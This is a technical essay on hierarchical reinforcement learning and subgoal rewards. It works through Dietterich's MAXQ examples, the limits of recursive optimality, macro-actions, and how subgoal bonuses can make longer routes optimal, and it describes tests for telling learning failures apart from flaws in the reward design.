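Missing a subgoal also makes learning harder if the agent moves on to the next one anyway. In the methods that *Strict Subgoal Execution* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) sets out to improve, the agent has a fixed number of steps to reach each subgoal and then moves on, whether or not it got there. The same choice of subgoal can therefore lead to many different states, which makes it hard for the higher-level policy to learn what that choice is worth. *Strict Subgoal Execution* removes the fixed limit and lets the agent keep trying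 until the episode runs out of time. If the agent still misses the subgoal, it gets no reward for the attempt and can't go on to another one.

The method also makes the planner avoid places where the agent tends to get stuck. It divides the map into squares and counts how often an episode ends in a square the agent was trying to leave. The more often this happens, the more the planner penalizes paths through that square. In a U-shaped maze, the trained agent eventually chose the final goal as its first subgoal and reached it directly.

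Even this strict rule checks only what the designer includes in the subgoal. In the maze, a subgoal is a position, and the agent reaches it by getting within a set straight-line distance. An agent could meet that condition from the wrong side of a thin wall, or while lying on its back and unable to walk. It can therefore satisfy one subgoal and still be unable to reach the next.

### Two subtasks that send the agent in circles

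Subtasks can also fail because of how they end. In Dietterich's example, a robot starts in the left room of a two-room maze and has to reach a goal, G, in the right room. Two doors connect the rooms, and every move gives a reward of −1. The robot runs one subtask in the left room, which ends when it leaves the room, and another in the right room, which ends when it reaches G.

At first the robot can move only north, south and east, so it can't go back once it has entered the right room. Dietterich then adds a west move. Suppose the designer also changes the right-hand subtask so that it ends successfully when the robot reaches G or leaves the room. The change looks reasonable because the left-hand subtask also ends when the robot leaves its room.

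The robot now has three ways to complete the right-hand subtask, and it learns to take the nearest. When it comes through the lower door, going to G takes six steps and gives a reward of −6, while going back through the door takes one step and gives −1. Its subtask in the left room is to leave, so it then returns to the right room. Unless it starts near G, it goes back and forth forever.

The cause is different from that of farming, because the robot gains nothing by going around in circles and loses 1 with every move. The level above can't correct this by learning that the loop loses reward, because it has only one subtask to call in each room. A designer who checked each subtask separately would find no problem, since each one ends successfully every time.

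Dietterich fixes this by adding a second test, the goal predicate, under which the right-hand subtask succeeds only if the robot has reached G. The termination predicate still ends the subtask when the robot leaves the room, but any ending other than success now carries Dietterich's usual penalty of −100. Going back through the door is then worth −101, so the robot goes to G.

The penalty has to be larger than the number of steps the robot saves by leaving, which is five here, so a penalty of 6 would be enough. Without discounting, even a penalty of 100 would fail in a room where G was more than 100 steps farther away than the door. Dietterich reports that it was easy to make mistakes in defining these tests in his experiments, and that such "undesired termination" bugs can be hard to avoid in more complex tasks.

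## Why can a fixed decomposition rule out the best solution?

Dividing a task into subtasks can make the best policy unavailable to the agent. In the earlier examples, by contrast, the agent could have carried out a better policy, but the reward or an end test gave it no reason to. Suppose the wall in the key-and-door task has a window, and the agent has an extra action for climbing through it. From the start, the exit is 6 steps away through the window and 20 steps away by way of the key and the door. The designer has the door in mind and divides the task into "fetch the key", "open the door" and "walk to the exit". All three subtasks allow turning and stepping. The first also allows picking up, and the second also allows opening. No subtask allows climbing, so the agent never climbs, however long it trains.

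Dietterich names two constraints that a MAXQ hierarchy puts on the agent. Within a subtask, the agent can use only the actions the programmer listed, which rules out climbing here. A subtask also runs until it reaches one of its end states, so every policy for a parent task must pass through end states of the subtasks it calls. Suppose the designer adds climbing to "walk to the exit" but lets that subtask start only when the door is open. The agent can then climb only after it has fetched the key and opened the door, when it no longer needs the window.

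A bonus for picking up the key, added to the task reward, would make the longer route more attractive, but the agent could still go through the window. With the hierarchy, every policy the learner can compare takes the longer route, so more training or better exploration can't reveal that the window route is shorter.

These constraints are also why hierarchies speed up learning. The programmer uses them to exclude policies that he or she expects to be bad. In Dietterich's taxi task, an illegal attempt to pick up or put down the passenger earns a reward of -10. During the navigation subtask, the taxi can only drive, so it never makes that mistake there. All the versions of MAXQ he tested did better than ordinary Q-learning at the start of training.

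### Three kinds of optimal policy

For an agent with a fixed decomposition, "optimal" can mean three things.

- A globally optimal policy has the highest expected return of all possible policies.
- A hierarchically optimal policy has the highest expected return among the policies the decomposition allows.
- In a recursively optimal policy, each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask alone, counting its pseudo-reward, given the policies of the subtasks it calls.

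A recursively optimal policy is always one that the decomposition allows, so the expected returns from the start satisfy

V_recursive ≤ V_hierarchical ≤ V_global

In the window example, with a reward of −1 per step and no discounting, the globally optimal policy has a value of −6, compared with −20 for the hierarchically optimal policy.

A hierarchy can fall short of the global optimum even when it allows every route. Dietterich built a "fickle taxi" task to show this. After the taxi has picked up the passenger and driven one square, the passenger changes the destination with probability 0.3. The best response is to head for the new destination at once. But the navigation subtask received its target when the parent task called it, and it ends only when the taxi reaches that target. If the old destination is six squares away, the taxi drives those six squares before it can head for the new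 one.

Learning methods differ in which optimum they reach. In Ron Parr's method, the programmer writes a partial policy and the agent learns the choices left open. According to Dietterich, this method converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, as does learning with a fixed set of options. MAXQ guarantees only a recursively optimal policy, which can be worse than another policy that the same hierarchy allows.

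### The two-room maze

Dietterich's two-room maze, in its original form without the west move, shows how a fixed decomposition can rule out the best solution. Each move gives a reward of −1. Leaving the left room by either exit earns the same pseudo-reward of 0, although the rest of the way to G is worth −2 from the upper exit and −6 from the lower one.

Take a hypothetical cell in the left room that is three steps from the upper exit and one step from the lower.

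| | Upper exit | Lower exit |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for reaching the exit | −3 | −1 |
| Reward from the exit to G | −2 | −6 |
| Whole route | −5 | −7 |
| Subtask's total with pseudo-rewards of 0 and 0 | −3 | −1 |
| Subtask's total with pseudo-rewards of −2 and −6 | −5 | −7 |

With pseudo-rewards of zero, the subtask's learner chooses the lower exit because reaching it gives a reward of −1 rather than −3, and the whole route then has a total reward of −7. The hierarchy also allows a better route, with a total of −5, because the subtask can end at the upper exit, but going there is not optimal for the subtask alone. Here the hierarchically optimal policy is also globally optimal, so the whole loss comes from training the subtask separately.

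The same thing happens wherever the lower exit is nearer by one, two or three steps, with a loss of three, two or one steps respectively. If the lower exit were nearer by more than four steps, it would be the right choice. The loss depends on what lies beyond the exits. If the lower exit led to a detour of 600 steps, the subtask would still choose it to save a single step. Dietterich's usual penalty of −100 for ending in the wrong place doesn't help, because the subtask is supposed to end at either exit.

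Pseudo-rewards of −2 and −6 repair the policy, as the last row of the table shows. Only the difference between them matters, so 0 and −4 would also work. But to find that difference, the designer has to solve the right-hand room first, to learn how far each exit is from G along the best path. In a maze with twenty rooms, the value of an exit depends on the best route through all the rooms beyond it. Hauskrecht, Meuleau and colleagues point out in *Hierarchical Solution of Markov Decision Processes using Macro-actions* (2013) that someone who knew these values would have no decision problem left to solve.

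An approximate guess may be good enough. Hauskrecht and colleagues prove that if every guess is within ε of the exit's true value, and the agent has a policy for each room that is best under those guesses, the result falls short of the optimum by at most

2εγ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and guesses that are off by 1, the bound is 18. If crossing a room always takes at least five steps, γ⁵ replaces γ in the formula and the bound drops to about 2.9. The actual loss may be much smaller, because the bound describes the worst case, in which the errors compound from room to room.

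For a designer who knows only the range of possible values, Hauskrecht and colleagues suggest spacing guesses evenly over the range for each exit and training one policy for every combination. If the values lie between −20 and 0, guesses spaced 2 apart include one within 1 of the true value. That takes 10 guesses per exit, so a room with two exits needs up to 100 policies and a room with four exits up to 10,000. The designer needs fewer policies if they know that two exits have similar values or that no reward lies inside the room.

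### What the separate training buys

Dietterich deliberately accepts recursive optimality. Suppose the goal moves from the top of the right-hand room to the bottom. The best exit from the left room changes with it, so a robot that always takes the best exit must account for the goal's position while it is still in the left room. With pseudo-rewards of zero, the robot can learn a policy for the exit subtask that doesn't depend on the goal. This policy is imperfect for both goals, but the robot can learn it once and use it for either.

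In his experiments on the fickle taxi task, MAXQ reached the hierarchically optimal level after about 40,000 steps when it ignored irrelevant parts of the state in this way, while ordinary Q-learning needed roughly twice as many. Without this simplification, MAXQ converged more slowly than ordinary Q-learning.

The benefit is smaller when every part of the state matters. In a large maze that Parr designed, Dietterich found essentially nothing to leave out, so MAXQ had to store 52,043 values, while ordinary Q-learning needed fewer than 16,704. MAXQ still learned about ten times faster because the hierarchy restricted what the agent could try. Dietterich did not know whether MAXQ had reached a recursively optimal policy, but he thought a policy he wrote by hand, using knowledge of the context, was surely better than the best recursively optimal one.

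### The same problem in planning

By the 1970s, researchers had met this problem in planning programs, which work out a sequence of actions before acting. In the Sussman anomaly, a program must stack three blocks with A on B and B on C. At the start, C sits on A, and B stands alone on the table. The natural subgoals are "A on B" and "B on C".

A planner that starts with "A on B" moves C to the table and puts A on B. To get B onto C, it then has to take A off, move B, and put A back, which makes five moves in total. A planner that starts with "B on C" achieves that subgoal in one move, but C is still on A, so it has to move B and then C to the table before it can put A on B. B is then no longer on C, and fixing that takes three more moves, for a total of seven. The best plan takes three moves: C to the table, B onto C, A onto B.

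So neither order gives the best plan if the planner solves each subgoal in the fewest moves. The best plan achieves "B on C" before "A on B", but it begins by moving C to the table, a move that isn't necessary for "B on C" alone. The robot in the two-room maze also has to take a longer route through one subtask to get the shortest route overall.

Whether a planner gets stuck depends on how firmly it commits to what it has already planned. *Subgoal Interactions and Planner Selection*, a tutorial slide, defines two subgoals as "trivially serializable" if every partial plan that achieves one of them can be extended to a plan that achieves both. Whether subgoals meet this definition depends on the kind of partial plan the planner builds. A planner that can insert a step anywhere can put "move C to the table" before "put B on C" and recover the best plan, but one that adds steps only at the end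 and may not undo "B on C" cannot reach the goal.

Korf (1985) gave a harder case, the 2×2×2 version of Rubik's Cube. Solving it divides naturally into subgoals, such as putting each small cube in its place in turn. Every solution method known to Korf had to break subgoals it had already achieved, though this doesn't prove that all methods must. A designer who prevented the agent from ever disturbing a finished piece would exclude every method Korf knew. Korf's solution was to search for macro-operators, fixed sequences of moves that may scramble the finished pieces along the way but put them back by the end.

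Lipovetzky and Geffner, in *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, show that many standard test domains are easy when the goal is a single condition. They use the same search procedure to split larger goals into subgoals and solve them. This is evidence that solving subgoals one after another often leads to a solution, but not that the solution is the shortest.

### Correcting the exit values

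A designer can let the algorithm revise the guessed exit values. *Decomposition Techniques for Planning in Stochastic Domains* (Dean and Lin, 1995) presents such a method. As Dietterich describes it, the algorithm starts with a guessed value for each end state, finds the best policy for every subtask under those guesses, and then solves the parent task with the subtask policies held fixed. This gives new values for the end states, and the algorithm repeats the process with them.

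In the two-room maze, suppose the algorithm first guesses that both exits are worth 0. The robot learns to use the nearest exit, and solving the right-hand room shows that the exits are worth −2 and −6. In the next round, the algorithm solves the left room with those values, and the robot chooses the correct exit. Two rounds are enough because the robot never goes back to the left room. When rooms lead into one another, new values for one room change the values of its neighbors, so the values take longer to settle.

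Dean and Lin proved that the process converges to a hierarchically optimal policy. But each round requires solving all the subtasks again, and Dietterich notes that this isn't always faster than solving the original problem without a hierarchy. The process also corrects only the values of the end states, so an agent using it would never discover the window in the key-and-door task.

Dietterich suggests, but doesn't test, a version that takes less computation, in which the agent moves a subtask's pseudo-reward a little toward the parent's current estimate each time the subtask ends. This version can't give every context its own best policy if the subtask ignores part of the state. Suppose the goal is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom, and that moving it swaps the exit values. Both pseudo-rewards then average −4, and the robot goes back to using the nearest exit.

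The algorithm in Bouvrie and Maggioni's *Multiscale Markov Decision Problems* (2012) passes information both ways between a coarse version of the problem and the detailed one. It divides the states into clusters connected by a few bottlenecks, solves a small problem whose only states are the bottlenecks, and uses that solution to improve the policies inside the clusters. It repeats these updates until nothing changes. Bouvrie and Maggioni prove that it reaches the global optimum from any starting point, because the detailed policy can still change.

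Dividing a problem into clusters can greatly reduce the computation needed to solve it. If the number of operations grows with the cube of the number of states, solving for 10,000 states at once takes on the order of 10¹² operations, while solving 100 clusters of 100 states takes on the order of 10⁸. For n states, Bouvrie and Maggioni give an amount of computation per round proportional to n·log n, provided that the problem divides neatly into clusters. A problem with many connections between its parts has no small set of bottlenecks to exploit.

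### One subtask for each exit

A designer can also avoid the guess by writing two subtasks for the left room, "leave by the upper exit" and "leave by the lower exit". From the cell in the table, the top level then compares −3 − 2 = −5 with −1 − 6 = −7 and chooses the upper exit. Dietterich similarly recommends that a programmer with a few candidate pseudo-rewards write one copy of the subtask for each and let the agent learn which to call. He also observes that earlier researchers had not noticed the problem with recursive optimality because each of their subtasks had only one end state.

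Hauskrecht and colleagues tested a set of macro-actions built this way, each a fixed policy for one room that runs until the agent leaves the room. They made one for each exit, and one more that keeps the agent inside in case the goal is there. This set still excludes some good behavior. If moves sometimes go astray, an agent heading for one exit can slip toward another that is just as good, but it keeps heading for the first. The set has no macro-action for leaving by whichever exit is nearer, which would do better.

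To measure the effect of such gaps, they tested two planners in three mazes, each with 25 randomly chosen goals. One planner used single moves throughout. The other used single moves in the room where the goal had changed and macro-actions everywhere else. They compared the planners by cost, where lower is better.

| Maze | Average cost with single moves | Average cost with macro-actions | Difference |
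|---|---|---|---|
| 36 states, 4 rooms | 5.96 | 6.01 | 0.8% |
| 66 states, 7 rooms | 8.55 | 9.73 | 13.8% |
| 121 states, 11 rooms | 9.96 | 10.72 | 7.6% |

In return, the planner solved each new problem about 20% faster. But preparing the macro-actions took between 5.5 and 24.5 seconds, and Hauskrecht and colleagues calculate that the time saved makes up for this only after 22 to 24 problems. For a single problem, using the decomposition took longer and produced a worse policy.

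### Keeping the single actions available

The most direct way to avoid excluding the best policy is to let the agent choose between its options and its ordinary (primitive) actions at every decision. Any policy it could follow without the options then remains available, including climbing through the window. Dietterich cites a proof by Sutton, Precup and Singh that learning then converges to the globally optimal policy. He adds that it is hard to prove anything about how much the options help, and that they may even hinder learning.

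One drawback of using macro-actions alongside primitive actions is the extra computation for each decision. In the 121-state maze, Hauskrecht and colleagues found that each sweep of value iteration took 0.045 seconds with primitive actions alone and 0.12 seconds with macro-actions added. A sweep took 0.019 seconds with only macro-actions and only the states at the borders between rooms. In that maze, the macro-actions alone gave a nearly optimal policy.

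Adding macro-actions can reduce the number of sweeps value iteration needs, because one macro-action can carry value across a whole room, but this depends on the initial estimates. Value iteration always takes the largest value, so adding an action can raise a new estimate but never lower it. Macro-actions therefore help estimates rise when they start too low, but can only slow their fall when they start too high. Hauskrecht and colleagues cite a proof that when the initial estimates are upper bounds on the true values, value iteration needs at least as many sweeps with added macro-actions as without them. Their maze planner minimized costs, which reverses these directions, and a poor initial estimate made it slower with both kinds of action than with primitive actions alone.

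These results concern planning with a known map. An agent learning from experience also has to find out what each option does, but the proof doesn't show that options would slow such an agent down.

### Interrupting a subtask

Another reply is to learn with the hierarchy but not commit to its subtasks when acting. In what Dietterich calls non-hierarchical execution, the agent returns to the top of the hierarchy after every action, even if a subtask is unfinished. It compares all the paths through the hierarchy and takes the first action on the best one. The fickle taxi can then turn around as soon as the passenger names a new destination.

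Averaged over 100 training runs on that task, the taxi reached globally optimal performance this way, while a taxi that finished each subtask settled at the hierarchically optimal level. Performance dropped temporarily during the switch because the taxi entered situations that the earlier policy had never led to. The taxi recovered quickly, however, and reached the hierarchically optimal level sooner than the other taxi did.

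A task devised by Leslie Kaelbling gave a more modest result. The agent travels between random points on a 10-by-10 grid by planning a route through a set of 12 landmarks. In Dietterich's example, the planned route takes 4 steps to the first landmark, 12 between landmarks, and 2 to the goal, or 18 in all, while the shortest path takes 10. An agent that can interrupt a subtask usually changes course before it reaches a landmark, because another landmark has become a better target. This saved about one action per trip on average. Ordinary Q-learning, which used no landmarks, eventually made trips about one action shorter still, so interruption recovered roughly half of the loss from using landmarks.

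Dietterich proves that the interrupting policy is never worse than the hierarchical policy whose values it uses, but it may not be better, even when a better policy exists. The two-room maze seems to be such a case. From the cell in the table, the robot's estimate for the rest of the journey is −6, because it has always left the room by the lower exit from there. This estimate is for the subtask as a whole, so it doesn't depend on which way the robot steps next. The robot therefore still heads for the lower exit even if it reconsiders at every step, unless the designer has given it a separate subtask for the upper one.

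An agent that can interrupt its subtasks anywhere also has to learn more, because the higher levels need accurate values for every state, not just those where a subtask can start or end. Dietterich warns that switching abruptly to interruption after ordinary training gives quite bad results. In the taxi task, he let a subtask run for up to 500 actions at first and lowered the limit by 10 after each trial until it reached one. He also tuned the settings for each method separately, so the results show what each can do on a small grid when carefully tuned.

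### Subtasks that count the task's own reward

A designer can also change what each subtask optimizes on the way to its end state. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* compares two ways of training an option to reach the same subgoal, the hallway between two rooms. Reaching the goal in the second room gives a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.99. Each step through a field between the start and the hallway gives a reward of −1. The best path goes around the field and has a discounted return of 0.99¹⁷, or about 0.84.

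One option ignored the task's reward and learned the shortest path to the hallway, which went straight through the field. The other learned to reach the hallway while collecting as much task reward as possible, and it went around the field. An agent restricted to the first option would have had to cross the field in every episode, even though the designer had chosen a sensible subgoal.

In the experiment, the planner could also use the primitive actions, so it found the best policy in every case. With the reward-respecting option, it got there much faster than with primitive actions alone. With the shortest-path option, it was slower than with no option. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives two possible reasons for the slowdown. The planner had to evaluate five choices in each state instead of four, and the shortest-path option was rarely part of a good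 route. The reward-respecting option also added a fifth choice and still helped, so the second reason probably matters more.

These subtasks also address the problem of exit values. When an option stops in a state, its learner adds the agent's current estimate of that state's value to the bonus for stopping there. In the two-room maze, a good estimate would supply the difference between −2 and −6, so the designer wouldn't have to guess it. Early in training, however, the estimates are poor, so the option chooses its exit poorly. The bonus is still needed because without it, the subtask would have nearly the same objective as the whole task, and solving it would probably add nothing new.

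## When does a subgoal bonus draw the agent away from a shorter route?

Subgoal bonuses can make a longer route score higher than the shortest one, so an agent may avoid the shortest route even when it is free to take any route. This differs from the problem with a fixed hierarchy, which can make the best policy impossible to carry out.

Paying each bonus only once per episode stops the agent from collecting it repeatedly, but doesn't prevent it from drawing the agent away from a shorter route. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which examines rewards generated by language models, notes that a one-time milestone bonus can still change which routes the agent prefers. *ELLA* (2021), a method that pays a bonus for completing low-level instructions, caps the bonus for each instruction to prevent cycles, and also requires that the bonuses create no new optimal policies.

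### A six-step route and a nine-step detour

Suppose the exit gives B = 10 and is six steps from the start. A detour passes one subgoal at step 3 and another at step 6, and reaches the exit at step 9. Each subgoal gives b once, and the direct route passes neither. The two returns are

direct route: γ⁵B

detour: γ²b + γ⁵b + γ⁸B

so the detour is better when

b > B · γ³(1 − γ³) / (1 + γ³)

At γ = 0.9, the direct route is worth 5.90 and the detour is worth 4.30 + 1.40b, so the detour is optimal for any b above about 1.14. At γ = 0.99, the direct route is worth 9.51 and the detour is worth 9.23 + 1.93b, so the threshold drops to about 0.15. The next table compares this detour with three others, all against the same six-step route.

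| Detour | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoals at steps 3 and 6, exit at step 9 | 1.14 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| Subgoal at step 3, exit at step 9 | 1.98 | 0.29 | 0.030 |
| Subgoals at steps 3, 6 and 9, exit at step 12 | 1.51 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| Subgoals at steps 6 and 9, exit at step 12 | 2.71 | 0.30 | 0.030 |

A subgoal bonus draws a patient agent away from a shorter route when the bonus exceeds roughly B·(1 − γ) times the number of extra steps per extra subgoal, where B is the reward for reaching the goal and γ is the discount factor. Subgoals that the agent would reach at the same time on either route don't affect this threshold.

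As long as γ is below 1, a designer can always make the direct route better again by raising the terminal reward B. With b = 1, B has to be above about 8.75 at γ = 0.9, 68 at γ = 0.99 and 668 at γ = 0.999. Without discounting, no terminal reward is large enough, because both routes earn it in full and the detour also earns 2b. The designer would then need a penalty c for each step. The detour's three extra steps add 3c in penalties, so the detour is still better if b is more than 1.5c.

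### How bonuses end up on the longer route

*Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) trained agents to find their way through city streets. An agent reaches the goal when it comes within 100 m of it, but can earn early rewards from 200 m away. At a distance of D meters, the early reward is (200 − D)/100 of the goal reward. Each location gives this reward only once, and only if the agent is getting closer, to keep the agent from collecting rewards around the goal instead of going there. According to the paper, a longer path could still earn slightly more. For example, passing one additional location 150 m from the goal would earn an extra half of the goal reward. The reported scores count only the rewards for reaching the goal.

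Designers may also reward a longer route because it is the only one they know. In an example from *Some Insights into Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2020), an agent carries food home through one of two tunnels. The designer would prefer the shorter route but knows only the longer one, through the left tunnel, and so gives a bonus for visiting that tunnel. To express the preference, the designer also lowers the reward for arriving home through the left tunnel from 1 to 0.8. The agent can earn the bonus only after a time limit runs out. The bonus is 0.6 with probability 0.8 and −0.2 otherwise, so it averages 0.44, more than twice the 0.2 taken off the reward for arriving.

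To discourage a detour through subgoals, a penalty for extra steps has to measure them over the whole route to the goal. *A Fully Controllable Agent in the Path Planning using Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) rewards subgoals regardless of path length, then penalizes the agent for taking more steps than necessary to reach each one. This penalty would be zero on the nine-step detour, because the agent takes the shortest path to each subgoal. Rewards for moving closer to the goal have a related weakness. *IncentRL* (2026) points out that an agent may have to move away from the goal to reach a door.

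### Two theorems for tasks with several routes

When every route passes the same subgoals in the same order, bonuses don't change the shortest path. Zhai and colleagues also prove two theorems for tasks with several routes, which may pass different subgoals but must each pass at least some minimum number. The theorems assume that moves are deterministic, that the agent can reach each subgoal at most once per episode, and that every subgoal gives the same reward b. The minimum distance from one subgoal to the next, or from a subgoal to the exit, is h. The agent follows the greedy policy after value iteration with values initialized to zero.

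The first result, Theorem 4.3, covers states from which the agent can't reach the exit without passing another subgoal. It says that the agent goes to the nearest subgoal it can reach directly if

γ + γ^h ≤ 1 and B/b < 1/(1 − γ^h)

An agent heading for the nearest subgoal needs only as many sweeps of value iteration as there are steps to that subgoal. By repeating this, the agent moves from one subgoal to the next until it can reach the exit directly. The theorem limits the terminal reward, B, because a very large B could make the agent skip the nearest subgoal for a farther one that is closer to the exit. The theorem therefore helps guarantee that the agent finds a route quickly, but that route may not be the shortest, because the nearest subgoal may lie off the shortest path.

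The first condition requires subgoals to be at least 22 steps apart at γ = 0.9 and at least 459 steps apart at γ = 0.99. It is this strict because the proof counts only the reward b for the nearest subgoal, but assumes the alternative route has an endless series of further subgoals, one every h steps. Routes in real tasks are rarely this unequal, so the agent may well go to the nearest subgoal even when the condition fails.

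The published theorem gives a second range for γ + γ^h > 1, in which B/b lies between 1/(1 − γ^h) and (1 − γ)/γ^(1+h). That range is empty, because the first number is smaller than the second only when γ + γ^h < 1. The proof for this range works when γ + γ^h < 1, where it raises the upper limit on B/b to (1 − γ)/γ^(1+h).

Theorem 4.4 covers states from which the agent can reach the exit directly. Let d be the distance to the exit and e the distance to the nearest subgoal. The agent takes the shortest path to the exit, after at least d sweeps, if d < e + h − 1 and

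d < e + log[(1 − γ^h)·B/b], when B/b < 1/(1 − γ^h)

d < e + log[B/(b + γ^h·B)], when B/b ≥ 1/(1 − γ^h)

The logarithms have base 1/γ, so they convert a ratio of rewards into a number of steps of delay. For example, when γ = 0.9, B = 10 and subgoals are at least 10 steps apart, the theorem guarantees the shortest path for b = 1 if the exit is at most 7 steps farther away than the nearest subgoal. For b = 5, the exit can be at most 1 step farther away, and for b = 8, it has to be at least 2 steps closer.

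The theorem doesn't cover the six-step route, because with e = 3 and h = 3 it requires d to be less than 5, however large the terminal reward is. The direct calculation shows that the agent still prefers that route whenever b is below 1.14. If the direct route took four steps instead of six, the theorem would guarantee that the agent prefers it for b below 1.71. The nine-step detour would become better only at about 2.13. The theorem's limit is lower because it covers every possible detour, including one that passes a single subgoal at step 3, reaches the exit at step 6, and becomes better at exactly 1.71.

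Both theorems therefore give sufficient conditions, not necessary ones. Zhai and colleagues leave for future work how tight the bounds are and how to extend them to tasks with random outcomes.

### Why the agent finds the detour first

A planner using value iteration can choose the detour at first even when the direct route is better. In the worked example with γ = 0.9 and b = 1, each leg of the detour takes three steps. After three sweeps, the planner can follow positive values along the whole detour to the exit, but the start square's estimate doesn't reflect the direct route until the sixth sweep. From then on, the planner prefers the direct route, which is worth 5.90, to the detour, which is worth 5.71.

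With b = 2, the planner's preferred route changes twice. The planner takes the detour after three sweeps and switches to the direct route at the sixth, when the detour's estimate is 2.80 because it doesn't yet include the exit. At the ninth sweep the exit adds 4.30 to the estimate, bringing it to 7.11, and the planner returns to the detour permanently. A designer who stopped after seven sweeps would think the bonuses had done no harm.

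### The four-door maze

Zhai and colleagues found that bonuses made learning much faster in their three-door maze. To test how bonuses affect path length, they used another MiniGrid maze, 9 by 9 squares, with four locked doors, each with its own key, and three routes to the exit. The shortest route took 12 steps and had the fewest doors. The agents could step forward, turn left or right, pick up a key and open a door. They received a bonus of 2 for picking up each key and for opening each door, at most once per episode. The terminal reward was 10 in one experiment and 1,000 in the other. For each combination of terminal reward and training length, Zhai and colleagues trained 100 agents using Q-learning with γ = 0.9 and tested each agent once.

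| Training episodes | Agents that reached the exit, B = 10 | Average steps, B = 10 | Agents that reached the exit, B = 1,000 | Average steps, B = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64 | 95.5 | 71 | 84.4 |
| 150 | 99 | 24.7 | 100 | 22.5 |
| 350 | 100 | 22.7 | 100 | 20.9 |
| 750 | 100 | 22.9 | 100 | 19.4 |
| 1,550 | 100 | 23.4 | 100 | 13.0 |
| 3,150 | 100 | 24.0 | 100 | 12.2 |

With a terminal reward of 10, every agent eventually took exactly 24 steps and collected 12 points in bonuses, the total for three keys and three doors. Taking 24 steps instead of 12 lowers the discounted terminal reward from 3.14 to 0.89, so the longer route is optimal if its discounted bonuses exceed the shorter route's by at least 2.25. If the shorter route has one key and one door, the longer route gives 8 more points before discounting, which could easily be at least 2.25 after discounting.

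With a terminal reward of 1,000, the shortest route is optimal because a single extra step lowers the discounted return by about 31 points, while all four keys and doors together add at most 16. After 150 episodes, every agent reached the exit, but the average path was still nearly twice as long as necessary. Agents approached the shortest route, taking close to 12 steps, only after 1,550 episodes or more.

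Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so a terminal reward of 1,000 with bonuses of 2 is equivalent to a terminal reward of 10 with bonuses of 0.02. Making the bonuses this small relative to the terminal reward didn't noticeably slow the agents in finding some route to the exit. But Zhai and colleagues don't report training any agents in this maze without bonuses, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the small bonuses helped, or whether agents without them would have found the shortest route sooner.

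The same pattern appeared with three deep reinforcement learning algorithms, DQN, PPO and A2C. Agents took the shortest route when the terminal reward was 1,000 and a longer route with more bonuses when it was 10. Zhai and colleagues trained ten agents with each algorithm and tested each agent ten times. They lowered the discount factor for DQN from 0.9 in the other mazes to 0.8 in this one, and note that the result depends on a suitable discount factor.

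These experiments support the trade-off but don't test the theorems' numerical limits. At γ = 0.9, Theorem 4.3 applies only when subgoals are at least 22 steps apart, but here the agent could collect a key, open a door and leave within 12 steps. Theorem 4.4 doesn't apply at the start either, because every route to the exit begins behind a locked door.

### When the direct route is still optimal

An agent may also keep taking a suboptimal detour because it stopped exploring before it found the direct route. The bonuses can cause this too, by leading the agent to the detour first.

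In the worked example with γ = 0.9 and b = 1, suppose the agent has learned the detour and chooses a random action on one step in ten. With five actions, it takes any particular action other than the learned one on 2% of steps. If it needs three such actions in a row to reach the direct route, it succeeds about once in 125,000 attempts. An agent that acted randomly on half of its steps would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts. Many designers reduce the rate of random actions during training, which makes the agent even less likely to find the direct route later.

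The shortcut maze from Sutton and Barto's textbook has no subgoal bonuses, so it shows this cause on its own. The agent first learns a long way around a barrier, and a shorter route opens at step 3,000. Weatherwax (2005) tried a variant of the learning algorithm suggested in one of the book's exercises and found that it didn't explore enough to find the new path. Dyna-Q+, which adds a bonus for exploration, did find an improved path. In another set of runs, Dyna-Q+ collected more reward than the same algorithm without that bonus at all three amounts of planning Weatherwax tried.

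Agents can settle for a worse exit in the same way. *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners* (2021) used a maze with an easily reached exit worth 0.5 and another worth 1. Its method trains a second learner to decide where to add rewards. That learner put them along the path to the exit worth 1, which helped the agent gradually switch to it. But which exit is optimal depends on the discount factor and the extra distance. The exit worth 0.5 is optimal if the other is at least 69 steps farther away at γ = 0.99, or at least seven steps farther away at γ = 0.9.

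Potential-based shaping provably leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so it can't make a detour optimal, but it can still interfere with exploration. *Goal-Space Planning with Subgoal Models* (2022) uses the estimated values of subgoals for this kind of shaping. Its subgoals may lie off the optimal path, and the paper warns that the guidance can make learning harder if it leads the agent to try optimal actions less often.

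### How to tell the two causes apart

The most direct test requires no further training. The designer makes the agent follow the shorter route and then the route it learned, and adds up the discounted rewards for each, including every bonus. If the shorter route scores higher, the agent failed to find or learn a better policy, and more exploration or a better algorithm may help. If the learned route scores higher, the reward function favors the detour, and better optimization will only make the agent more likely to take it.

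Ng's lecture *Advice for applying Machine Learning* teaches the same comparison for learning systems in general, and his *Machine Learning Yearning* calls it the "Optimization Verification test". In one example from the lecture, a helicopter controller learns in a simulator to minimize the helicopter's squared distance from a desired position, but flies much worse than a human pilot. If the pilot's flight also scores better on the formula the controller learned from, the algorithm is at fault. If the controller's flight scores better despite being worse, the formula is at fault.

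In the worked example at γ = 0.9, the direct route scores 5.90. With b = 1, the detour scores 5.71, so an agent that keeps taking it has a learning problem. With b = 2, the detour scores 7.11, so the problem is the reward. The designer has to calculate these scores with the discount factor used in training. Without discounting, the detour would score 12 and the direct route 10 at b = 1, and the designer would wrongly conclude that the reward was the problem. If moves have random outcomes, the designer also has to average each route's score over many runs.

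This test works only if the designer knows a better route to compare. In a small maze, the designer can instead run value iteration to convergence on the altered reward, which finds the optimal route under that reward. But in a large task, a shortcut that nobody has noticed will go untested.

A second test starts the agent on the direct route, for example by having it imitate demonstrations, then continues training with the same bonuses and plenty of exploration. If the agent returns to the detour, it is following the altered reward. If it stays on the direct route, it probably had trouble finding that route before. Ye and colleagues' Kangaroo experiment resembles this test, because pretraining got the agent out of its corner and it didn't go back during further training on the game's score.

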